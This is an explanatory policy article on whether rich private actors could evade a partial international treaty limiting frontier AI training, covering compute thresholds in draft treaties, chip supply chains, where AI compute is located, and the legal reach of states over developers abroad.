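# Can Wealthy Private Actors Secretly Build Prohibited AI When Only Some States Join a Treaty?

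## What would a partial AI agreement be, and who might evade it?

A partial AI agreement is a treaty that limits AI development and that some states with relevant resources have not joined. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and any of them would probably start out partial because governments rarely all ratify a treaty at the same time. Discussions of incomplete membership usually focus on rival governments, but it also matters for private actors, meaning people, companies and other groups that are not governments, even if a government tolerates or funds them. A private actor with enough money might build what the treaty forbids, either in a state that has not joined or secretly inside one that has.

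Suppose a software billionaire owns an AI laboratory, and her home state joins a treaty that halts the training of the most capable models. Most of the laboratory's work becomes illegal there, so she moves her engineers and money to a state that hasn't joined, registers a new company and continues. Her work is a prohibited project, meaning AI development that the treaty would forbid if it took place in a party state, but it may be legal where the computers are located. Whether her home government still has jurisdiction over her depends on treaty law. The draft treaties define what she must not build mostly by the amount of computing involved.

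### Why the drafts regulate computing power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, computers set these numbers by repeatedly running the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measuring how far its output is from the target, and adjusting the parameters slightly. Developers then do post-training, a further and usually smaller round of training that shapes how the model answers questions and works through problems. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the parameters so that anyone can download the models and develop them further.

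All of this takes compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in training. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, but real training runs take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

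The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, published the most detailed draft treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to build it safely. It regulates the amount of computing used in training as a proxy for danger, though Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They chose scale because it is tied to physical objects. Frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day, needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a handful of firms make. These chips have to be bought, housed and powered, which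 makes them harder to hide than code, which can be copied in seconds and leaves little trace.

The proxy also becomes less accurate over time because better methods get more ability out of the same number of FLOP, so a limit that is safe when diplomats write it may not stay safe. MIRI therefore proposes restricting some research as well. According to its *Summary* of the draft, the restricted areas would include more efficient AI chips, training distributed over many sites, and methods that sharply cut the compute a powerful model requires.

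*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes three jobs for inspectors under a treaty of this type. They must keep the chips they already monitor from forbidden uses, make sure that newly made chips enter the monitored system, and find hidden capacity, meaning chips they do not know about or cannot locate. The paper covers only technical feasibility, not law or sovereignty. Those questions matter under a partial agreement, because a non-party state may hold a large data centre that is visible in satellite images but that inspectors have no right to enter, so its chips could be used in secret.

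### Where the proposed limits lie

Three other proposals also set numerical limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of all four.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training monitored or licensed above | Limits on hardware |
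|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (monitored) | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must move to monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None specified | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second; ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second; ban above 10^20 |

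The strictest ban and the loosest differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Of the four proposals, only MIRI's draft would make it illegal to repeat either run. According to an estimate that MIRI cites, around thirty models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid a run of that size, while Miotti and Aguirre would license it.

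The hardware limits are just as far apart. Assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, Miotti's proposal requires a license from about 100 H100s and bans anything from about 10,000. Aguirre's requires a license from about 1,000 and sets the ban at about 100,000. MIRI's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Above that limit, MIRI's draft requires owners to move their chips into a facility overseen by the treaty's technical body, not just to register.

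A low threshold leaves a wide margin below the level at which models become dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues prefer it, but it also increases the number of people who could break the rule. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the cost of enforcement to rise as the threshold falls. A ban that begins at 10^27 FLOP leaves few possible violators, nearly all of them famous, but it permits every model below that size. Whether a billionaire could evade the treaty therefore depends on the draft. Under MIRI's draft, our founder would be in breach at home with a training run smaller than several that laboratories had completed by 2025. Under Aguirre's, she could lawfully use two hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek used for R1, provided she had a licence.

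MIRI's draft treaty also lets the technical body revise these thresholds, and in an emergency its director-general could change key ones for up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. A project that was legal when it started might therefore become prohibited partway through.

MIRI's draft also begins as a partial agreement, between the United States and China. Other states join later, and the two countries encourage holdouts to accept. Scher and colleagues think a halt must eventually reach every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years under a US-Chinese pact without global enforcement. These estimates date from late 2025 and concern competitors that start out behind. A company founder who emigrates is a harder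 case, because she brings people who have already worked at the frontier.

### What exists in December 2026

No international agreement currently sets a binding limit on frontier AI development. Instead, governments and companies have made voluntary commitments, issued declarations and held talks.

The best-known partial AI agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the one-page accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring of what models can do, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of them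 limits the size of a training run. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the ceremony but did not sign.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official points out that the companies in the Accord "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, and that "will" appears only where they promise to keep meeting. The official previously negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government's foreign investment committee. A company that ignored the Accord would not breach any obligation that a court could enforce.

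Washington and Beijing have moved further, though they have put little in writing. At a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also created a regular AI dialogue. Sources told Reuters that by mid-November the channel was still not working and officials were relying on direct contact with one another, according to an account carried by VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

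Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific summit. On 20 November Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails were, give a timetable or explain how they would be applied. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. Shortly before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump's announcement gives only slight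 reason to revise that forecast. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) puts the end of their current trade truce at 10 January 2027.

Since September the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for artificial intelligence in general. MIRI's draft uses "superintelligence" for something far narrower that does not yet exist. The similar terms could cause confusion in a treaty text, because an American promise about "SI" would not be a promise about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

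The most ambitious current plan is the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November and Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good while keeping it out of the hands of bad actors. They include no compute threshold or ban. Burnham hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that hope alongside Trump's remark in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

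An agreement among all G20 members would still be partial, because the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Singapore and Israel are not members. In November, all four signed an American-led declaration with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India that commits them to work against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China, one of the two leading AI powers, is outside that arrangement and objects to closed groupings in the field. The declaration is an example of a partial grouping, though it protects supply chains and does not limit what its signatories build.

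### Who might evade a treaty

Private actors can be divided into four types by how much they can spend and how many people have to know what they are doing.

An established AI company has everything a prohibited project needs. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion. But such a company could hardly hide, because it has thousands of employees, well-known data centres, investors, auditors and customers, mostly in states likely to join a treaty. If it evaded the treaty, it would more plausibly do so openly, by shifting work to a foreign subsidiary or arguing that its next model falls outside the ban.

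A laboratory funded by one person's fortune, like our founder's, has less money and fewer people who know what it is doing. One person can decide to go ahead without persuading a board or informing shareholders. The motive may not be profit. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk's explanation that he joined the race towards superintelligence because it would happen with or without him. A partial treaty makes that reasoning easier to accept, since development would continue in the states that had not joined.

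Some firms are private only in name. The state behind them may supply land, electricity, money and police protection while denying responsibility for the result. Such firms only loosely fit the definition of a private actor, and much of what they could achieve is better understood as evasion by a government. They still belong on the list because other states would have to work out whether they were facing a private actor or a government before choosing a response.

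Criminal and ideological groups have the least money of the possible evaders, and no legitimate business that would explain a large order of chips. Their chances of evading an agreement depend almost entirely on where it sets the compute threshold. A training run of 10^27 FLOP is far beyond any ordinary group of this kind. Further training of an open-weight model needs much less compute, which is one reason MIRI's draft has a separate, lower limit for post-training.

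### What each of them would have to hide

Location matters as much as wealth. A project in a state that has joined the treaty can survive only if it stays secret, because its existence is an offence or evidence of one, and the state can use its police, courts and tax records against it. MIRI's draft adds short-notice inspections and protected channels for whistleblowers. Throughout training, suppliers, neighbours, the electricity company or any disaffected employee could expose the project. An established company has almost no chance of keeping it secret. A laboratory funded by a single fortune has a better chance because it is smaller. A criminal group has no alternative to hiding, since most states would prosecute it.

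In a non-party state that tolerates the work, discovery does not by itself end a project, and the founder can operate openly. She may still want secrecy to delay a reaction from the treaty's parties, which might cut off her chips, freeze her assets or, under MIRI's draft, attack the site as a last resort. She can hide what a data centre is used for without hiding that it exists. Ordinary commercial AI work is excellent cover for a forbidden training run when no inspector can ask to see the workload. A firm with state backing gains most from this position. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a state can close its airspace to surveillance aircraft, although it cannot stop satellites from passing overhead.

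The host's tolerance may not last, and the home state may object to the move itself. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, and spoke of penalties for those that tried. His concern was investment and jobs at home, but if our founder's home state were the United States, such a rule would apply to her before she had trained anything. States can also change sides. MIRI's draft lets a party state withdraw after twelve months' notice, so it might become a haven.

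A project can also be spread over several countries, with the company in one, the money in another, the engineers in a third and the chips in a fourth. The project doesn't need to own the chips, because remote access, usually through a cloud provider, lets a customer use hardware in another country over a network. Each part may look ordinary and may be legal where it is, so the project has to conceal the connection between them. That is easier than hiding a building from the police, but the secret is more fragile in one respect, because a single bank, landlord or former employee who knows two of the parts can lead investigators to the rest. MIRI's draft would have parties send what they find to one central office, which could connect the parts, but a non-party state would have no duty to send it anything.

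## How much does it matter which states stay out?

A prohibited project can find lawyers, bankers and programmers in dozens of countries, but most countries have few AI chips. A state that stays out of the treaty therefore matters to a private actor mainly because of the chips already on its territory and any part of the chip supply chain it controls.

### Who controls the supply of new chips

American companies design most AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon, with a small but growing share for the Chinese company Huawei. Chip designers depend on specialised software, and the research group MacroPolo names two American suppliers, Cadence and Synopsys.

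A factory then uses light to print the design onto silicon wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. According to MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes eighteen months to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. It does this in only a couple of plants, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted MIRI's treaty.

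A finished processor is useless for frontier AI without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market. The last major step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a single unit, and TSMC leads there too. The research institute Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor fabrication. A newcomer who persuaded a factory to make processors would still need memory and packaging, most of which goes to four of the world's richest companies.

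In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University reports that each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The key firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield proposes that these five allies form a "Secure Chips Agreement" and sell advanced chips only to states that accept international safeguards on frontier AI.

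A government with a firm on the list doesn't necessarily control that link. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where a company is headquartered from where it produces. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland to only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts production for four. A government may therefore be able to give orders to a company's directors or send inspectors to its factory, but not both. Stopping a chip from being made is still much easier than making one, which helps a coalition. A manufacturer needs every link, so a government that reliably controls any one of them can deny chips to an outsider.

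China is the only state trying to build its own complete chip supply chain. ASML does not ship its EUV machines there, and *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan) cites an estimate that only 26% of the chips from the most advanced mass-production process at SMIC, China's main chip foundry, are usable, compared with 90% for similar chips at TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making high-bandwidth memory on a small scale, which might ease that limit. China could also withhold supplies that foreign chipmakers use. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and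 that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers use come from China.

### Where the existing chips are

Controlling the supply chain affects chips that have not been made yet. Tens of millions of H100-equivalents have already left the factory or soon will, and a treaty would also have to deal with those, wherever they are.

In figures published on 27 October 2026, Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. The American share is rising. In Epoch's yearly series, reproduced in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60% to 63% of new compute a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成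 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same data, adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number, many of them weaker models.

Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But the people using a chip may not own it or be in the same country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the largest systems allow remote access, so a project in a state with no chips may be running on chips in Virginia.

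A state with a negligible share of world compute can still have enough to break any of the proposed thresholds. Stanford HAI puts worldwide capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 18% of that is about 3 million. At full speed, those chips could perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest ban threshold among the four proposals, in under four days. No single project could gather them, because they belong to many owners in many countries, most of which are friendly to the United States.

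The same goes for new chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Starting from Stanford's figure, another year of growth at that rate would add about 39 million H100-equivalents. If non-party states got 1% of those, they would gain nearly 400,000, about four times the size at which Aguirre's proposal bans a cluster outright.

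### What a private actor would find in each kind of state

The MIRI team expects smaller countries to hesitate to join because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies. A small state with few chips can offer our founder a company registration, residence permits and a government that won't ask what she is building, but it can't offer her compute. Many bigger countries couldn't either. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. In any of these countries, she would have to import hardware or rent it over a network, and either way the supplier would probably be in a party state.

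Her next problem would be electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled data-centre finances and concluded that how soon a site starts running matters more than energy prices or taxes. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site over $500 million across its life. Few small states can connect a large site to the grid quickly. A small haven would suit her better for work that needs ideas more than chips, such as research into training methods that need less compute, and a treaty that counted only FLOP would not cover that work.

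A rich state that already hosts large data centres is far more useful to a billionaire trying to build prohibited AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United Arab Emirates and the United States as the top places to build, largely because major projects move fastest there. Some Gulf data centres will also need customers. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute, Saudi Arabia's expansion depends on renting out large amounts of chip capacity, but American frontier laboratories have already committed to other suppliers for most of their training compute through 2027. Operators short of customers would welcome a billionaire who wanted to rent thousands of chips for months.

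The Gulf states, however, have a weak position in the supply chain. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and provides the advanced technology in return. If the United States joined a treaty and the Emirates did not, the United States could stop further shipments of chips. It could not so easily switch off the chips already installed, and those might be enough for a project that needed only one large training run. Belfield expected the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their imports, which makes them plausible holdouts, but their dependence on American hardware also gives them an unusually strong reason to join. War is a further risk for anyone who sets up a project there. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a conflict that slowed the Emirates' projects by eighteen months would drop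 the country to fourth place.

States that make chips or chip equipment may have little compute. South Korea has no major known AI cluster, yet two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are Korean. If South Korea stayed out, our founder could buy memory there, but she would still need processors from Taiwan and a chip design. The treaty would lose more than she gained, because its parties could no longer rely on Korean memory makers to refuse to sell to other outsiders.

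How soon a state's absence would matter depends on what it supplies. If the Netherlands stayed out and kept selling EUV machines to anyone, a buyer would still need years to build a factory around them. Taiwan's absence would matter within months, because TSMC could take an outsider's order at once. Even then, money might not be enough. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, calls chip production the binding constraint on AI's expansion and says that additional factories take years to build. A private buyer would have to outbid Nvidia's customers for manufacturing capacity, and TSMC would have to risk losing the business of American chip designers and its access to Dutch machines. Including Taiwan would also be diplomatically difficult, because most governments do not recognise it as a state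 and China claims it. A treaty that included China might therefore have to bind TSMC through a side arrangement.

If the United States stayed out, a private actor would have little need to evade the treaty. An American founder could build at home, and a foreign one could move to the United States, which has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and most of its frontier companies. The other suppliers could in principle refuse to serve American firms, but they are American allies, and it is hard to imagine them trying.

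If China stayed out of the treaty, foreign developers would benefit less than its size suggests. Chips are scarce there, and Heffernan reports that Chinese regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips. A large foreign laboratory could hardly operate there without official approval. Chinese companies are the most likely to benefit, though the government would have much more say than they would in whether they went ahead. A few per cent of Nvidia's output looks small in a race against American companies, but it would give them ample computing power for training runs far above MIRI's threshold.

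### The argument that a coalition of suppliers is enough

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective. In a later post, the MIRI team calls partial adoption "not a deal-breaker". Both statements can be true if the halt can cover countries that don't sign, and the post explains how that might work.

The team argues that if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Coalition members would stop exporting chips and the machines that make them, and would gather their own chips into monitored clusters so that outsiders could not rent them for forbidden work. The stock of chips outside the coalition would shrink as they wore out and became obsolete. Any project that still tried to train a dangerous model would be slow, short of hardware and easy to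 notice, and the coalition could deter it, find it or, as a last resort, disrupt it.

Without the scheme, Scher and colleagues expect a delay of about six months from an American pause alone, and perhaps a couple of years from a US-Chinese agreement without global enforcement. The scheme has to improve on these delays. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) supports the shorter estimate with a more recent figure from the Institute for Progress, which estimates that the United States leads China by about 6.5 months. By the institute's analysis, America's advantage of roughly sixteen to one in training compute should give it a thirteen-month lead, but Chinese laboratories recover about half of that through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

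Both estimates measure how long a follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. They don't measure how long it would need to build something more dangerous, and Scher and colleagues say the distance from today's frontier to superintelligence is unclear. The follower's progress might slow once it caught up, because it would have no stronger model left to distill. MIRI's figure of a couple of years also assumes that the third-placed developer can keep buying chips. Export controls are meant to prevent this, so a US-Chinese agreement that includes the suppliers should last longer, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

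A coalition of Belfield's five allies could deny new state-of-the-art chips to a small country or a Gulf state, but it could not stop China, which already has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and makes its own chips. MIRI adds China for this reason, and names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the other necessary members. Combining the two proposals gives a coalition of the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Even these six would leave existing chips in the Gulf and elsewhere in Europe and Asia outside the treaty. MIRI acknowledges this and calls it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

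Stockpiled chips would stay useful for longer under a treaty that halts frontier AI development. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile chips because a company with last year's chips soon falls behind. This is true while the frontier keeps advancing, but under a halt, a holdout would have no advancing competitors to keep up with. A five-year-old chip performs as many operations as it did when new, and better training methods would make it more useful still. Only physical wear would then reduce the stock, and an owner could slow that by using the chips sparingly.

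### The argument that restraint favours the careless

The MIRI team presents the opposing case and then answers it. The argument is that a treaty slows the developers who are cautious enough to obey it, while those who do not care about the danger continue and, under partial membership, may take the lead. The result could be worse than an open race that a careful company would have won.

Researchers would be the first to move to states outside the treaty. Few people can advance frontier AI, and our founder's engineers are among them. MIRI concedes that even a handful of such people could give a non-party programme disproportionate ability. It proposes legal duties that follow people abroad, travel restrictions for those with sensitive knowledge, and paid posts in safer research for former developers, which would raise the pay a rogue laboratory has to offer. The posts seem the most promising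 measure for ordinary engineers, but they would do little to keep someone who is already rich and believes in the project.

Companies are harder to move than people because they cannot take their data centres with them. A firm that left the United States would leave behind most of its compute, and if the coalition worked as designed, it could not buy replacement chips or rent its old ones to continue the prohibited work. Relocation is a serious threat mainly where the destination already has chips, as in the Gulf, or where algorithms matter more than hardware.

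Commercial pressure acts more slowly. Firms outside the treaty would avoid the cost of compliance, so they could undercut firms inside it, and they might also offer more capable models. Price already matters a lot in this market. Heffernan notes that Chinese models often lead in usage on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, because they are cheap and open-weight. The MIRI team proposes that parties ban imports of AI services from non-party states. This would protect firms inside the treaty in their home markets but not in third countries, and it would be difficult to apply to an open-weight model that anyone can download.

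Those losses would give firms a reason to lobby their governments against joining. Firms in holdout states would have a stronger reason, since they would keep the profits of a dangerous project while everyone shared the damage. MIRI proposes rewarding members with access to the coalition's supervised compute for beneficial uses, and helping poorer countries with costs. That may persuade a government with no frontier industry, but it would do little to offset what the largest American companies stand to lose. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five of them would spend roughly $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for China's major companies. Lobbying would therefore be heaviest in the United States, whose membership the coalition cannot do without.

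A partial treaty could also collapse quickly. If a holdout seemed close to superintelligence and the parties doubted that they could stop it, those with large clusters might abandon the treaty and race to build superintelligence themselves. The MIRI team acknowledges this danger. It depends as much on what governments believe about a rival as on what the rival has built.

*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* is part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares’s 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that a government that understood the danger would gain nothing by racing to build superintelligence, because superintelligence would kill that country’s people too. It adds that a state would defect only if its leaders thought the odds were good, say a 95% chance of wealth and power against a 5% chance of extinction, and that a determined alliance could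 deter even them. The argument is less reassuring about private actors, because a project needs only one rich person who likes those odds and a host government that has not thought hard about them.

### When a partial agreement is safer than none

Much of this dispute depends on how much the developer's care affects the outcome. Suppose that without a treaty, a careful company would reach superintelligence first, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that a careless developer who reached it would run a 30% chance. Suppose also that a treaty stops the careful company until a safe method exists but leaves the careless developer free to try. The treaty then lowers the risk only if the careless developer has less than a one in three chance of reaching superintelligence before the safe method exists. In general, that chance must be smaller than the careful developer's risk divided by the careless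 one's.

Yudkowsky and Soares think anyone who built superintelligence with present methods would cause extinction. If so, both risks are close to 100%, the ratio is close to one, and a treaty is worth having even if outsiders will probably succeed in the end. Someone who thinks careful developers are much safer needs a treaty with fewer gaps. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are closer to this view. They don't discuss a halt, but they argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so an AI race led by such governments carries a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. If they are right, a treaty that bound the democracies and left China free could well be worse than no treaty.

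The supply-chain argument concerns an outsider's chance of success. It holds only if frontier AI continues to require large numbers of advanced chips, and if the supplier states join and keep refusing to supply outsiders for as long as the halt lasts. On the first condition, Belfield writes that the case for chip controls would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if training could be spread over many sites. The MIRI team thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage, but warns that every year of delay before a treaty makes the problem harder.

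If all six supplier states join, a small country's refusal to sign barely changes the odds that an outsider builds prohibited AI. A Gulf state's refusal changes them more, depending on how many chips it has installed before the treaty takes effect. If China stays out, the odds are high enough that the treaty makes sense only to people who think careful development is nearly as dangerous as careless development. If the United States stays out, the company most likely to build superintelligence would probably have no obligation to stop.

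## Does the law reach a private developer in a state that has not joined?

A coalition of chip suppliers could cut off most outside countries from new hardware, but stopping a particular laboratory abroad requires legal authority over its owner, staff, money or equipment. A treaty does not provide that authority directly, because it binds only states. A private developer has to obey it only if a state with authority over that developer has made it national law.

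### Why outsiders owe nothing

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that governs treaties, requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith throughout their territory. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts most of it as customary law. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the equivalent rule for treaties involving international organisations, calls consent a fundamental principle and finds that the drafters argued mainly about the principle's consequences and exceptions.

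A non-party government that welcomes our founder therefore violates no treaty obligation. It can license her laboratory, connect it to the grid and ignore letters from the treaty's inspectors. Even the parties have only a modest duty to respond. According to MIRI's summary of its draft, they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in non-party states, but they don't have to take such measures themselves.

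Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has not joined a treaty can still accept a single obligation from it in writing, so a Gulf government that dislikes inspections might still agree not to host foreign laboratories. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, and inviting in a project that the treaty exists to stop would be hard to reconcile with that duty. A treaty rule can also become customary law that binds states outside the treaty, but this usually takes years of consistent practice, and a state that objects throughout is normally exempt.

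Within states that have joined a treaty, whether its ban reaches private actors depends on national legislation. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty forbids to states, to set criminal penalties, and to extend those penalties to its nationals abroad. The convention took effect in 1997, and in 2024 the OPCW, which administers it, counted 164 of 193 parties that had reported such laws. Only 128 had laws covering all the initial measures the OPCW looks for, and 29 had yet to adopt legislation or submit it. A private actor may therefore find a party without such laws almost as useful as a non-party, because it has no statute under which to prosecute anyone.

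### What a party state can do by itself

International law gives states considerable power to make rules about conduct abroad but very little power to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. Our founder's home state could indict her for what she does abroad, but to arrest her it would have to wait until she entered its territory or persuade another government to hand her over.

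Nationality is the firmest basis for such an indictment, and American export rules already use it. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, have needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China. Equipment suppliers pulled American staff out of Chinese plants within days of the rule being published. The United States has also enforced its sanctions against a citizen living abroad. Virgil Griffith, an American software developer who lived in Singapore, gave a talk on cryptocurrency in North Korea in 2019. The FBI arrested him at Los Angeles airport later that year, and in 2022 a court sentenced him to more than five years in prison for conspiring to violate US sanctions.

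A nationality rule for frontier AI would have to cover few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. Laws in the United States and China would cover many of them, though plenty of researchers at American companies are citizens of other countries.

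Our founder could change her citizenship, however. Several Caribbean states grant citizenship in return for an investment of a few hundred thousand dollars, a trivial sum for a billionaire. She would still be liable for offences she committed before giving up her old citizenship, and a careful legislature could cover anyone who was a citizen when the project began. If she renounced her citizenship before the law took effect, her former country would need some other basis for prosecuting her.

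Extradition is a bigger obstacle. A state has to surrender a suspect only if a treaty requires it. Most extradition treaties apply only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, and a prohibited project will often be legal in the host state. Many states also refuse to extradite their own citizens, so the host could protect our founder by naturalising her. She would be safe there but would risk arrest in any party state she passed through.

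A party state can act against a project through its owners and funding even when all the staff are foreign. It can forbid companies on its territory to finance a laboratory abroad, order banks to refuse payments, and freeze assets. These measures could hurt a software billionaire whose fortune is mostly shares in a company at home more than an arrest warrant would. The state has less power once the money has left and a foreign company owns the laboratory, because international law generally treats a company as a national of the state that registered it, whoever the shareholders are. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European subsidiaries of American firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to deliver anyway, and the administration lifted the ban that November. A host government could issue a similar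 order to protect a laboratory.

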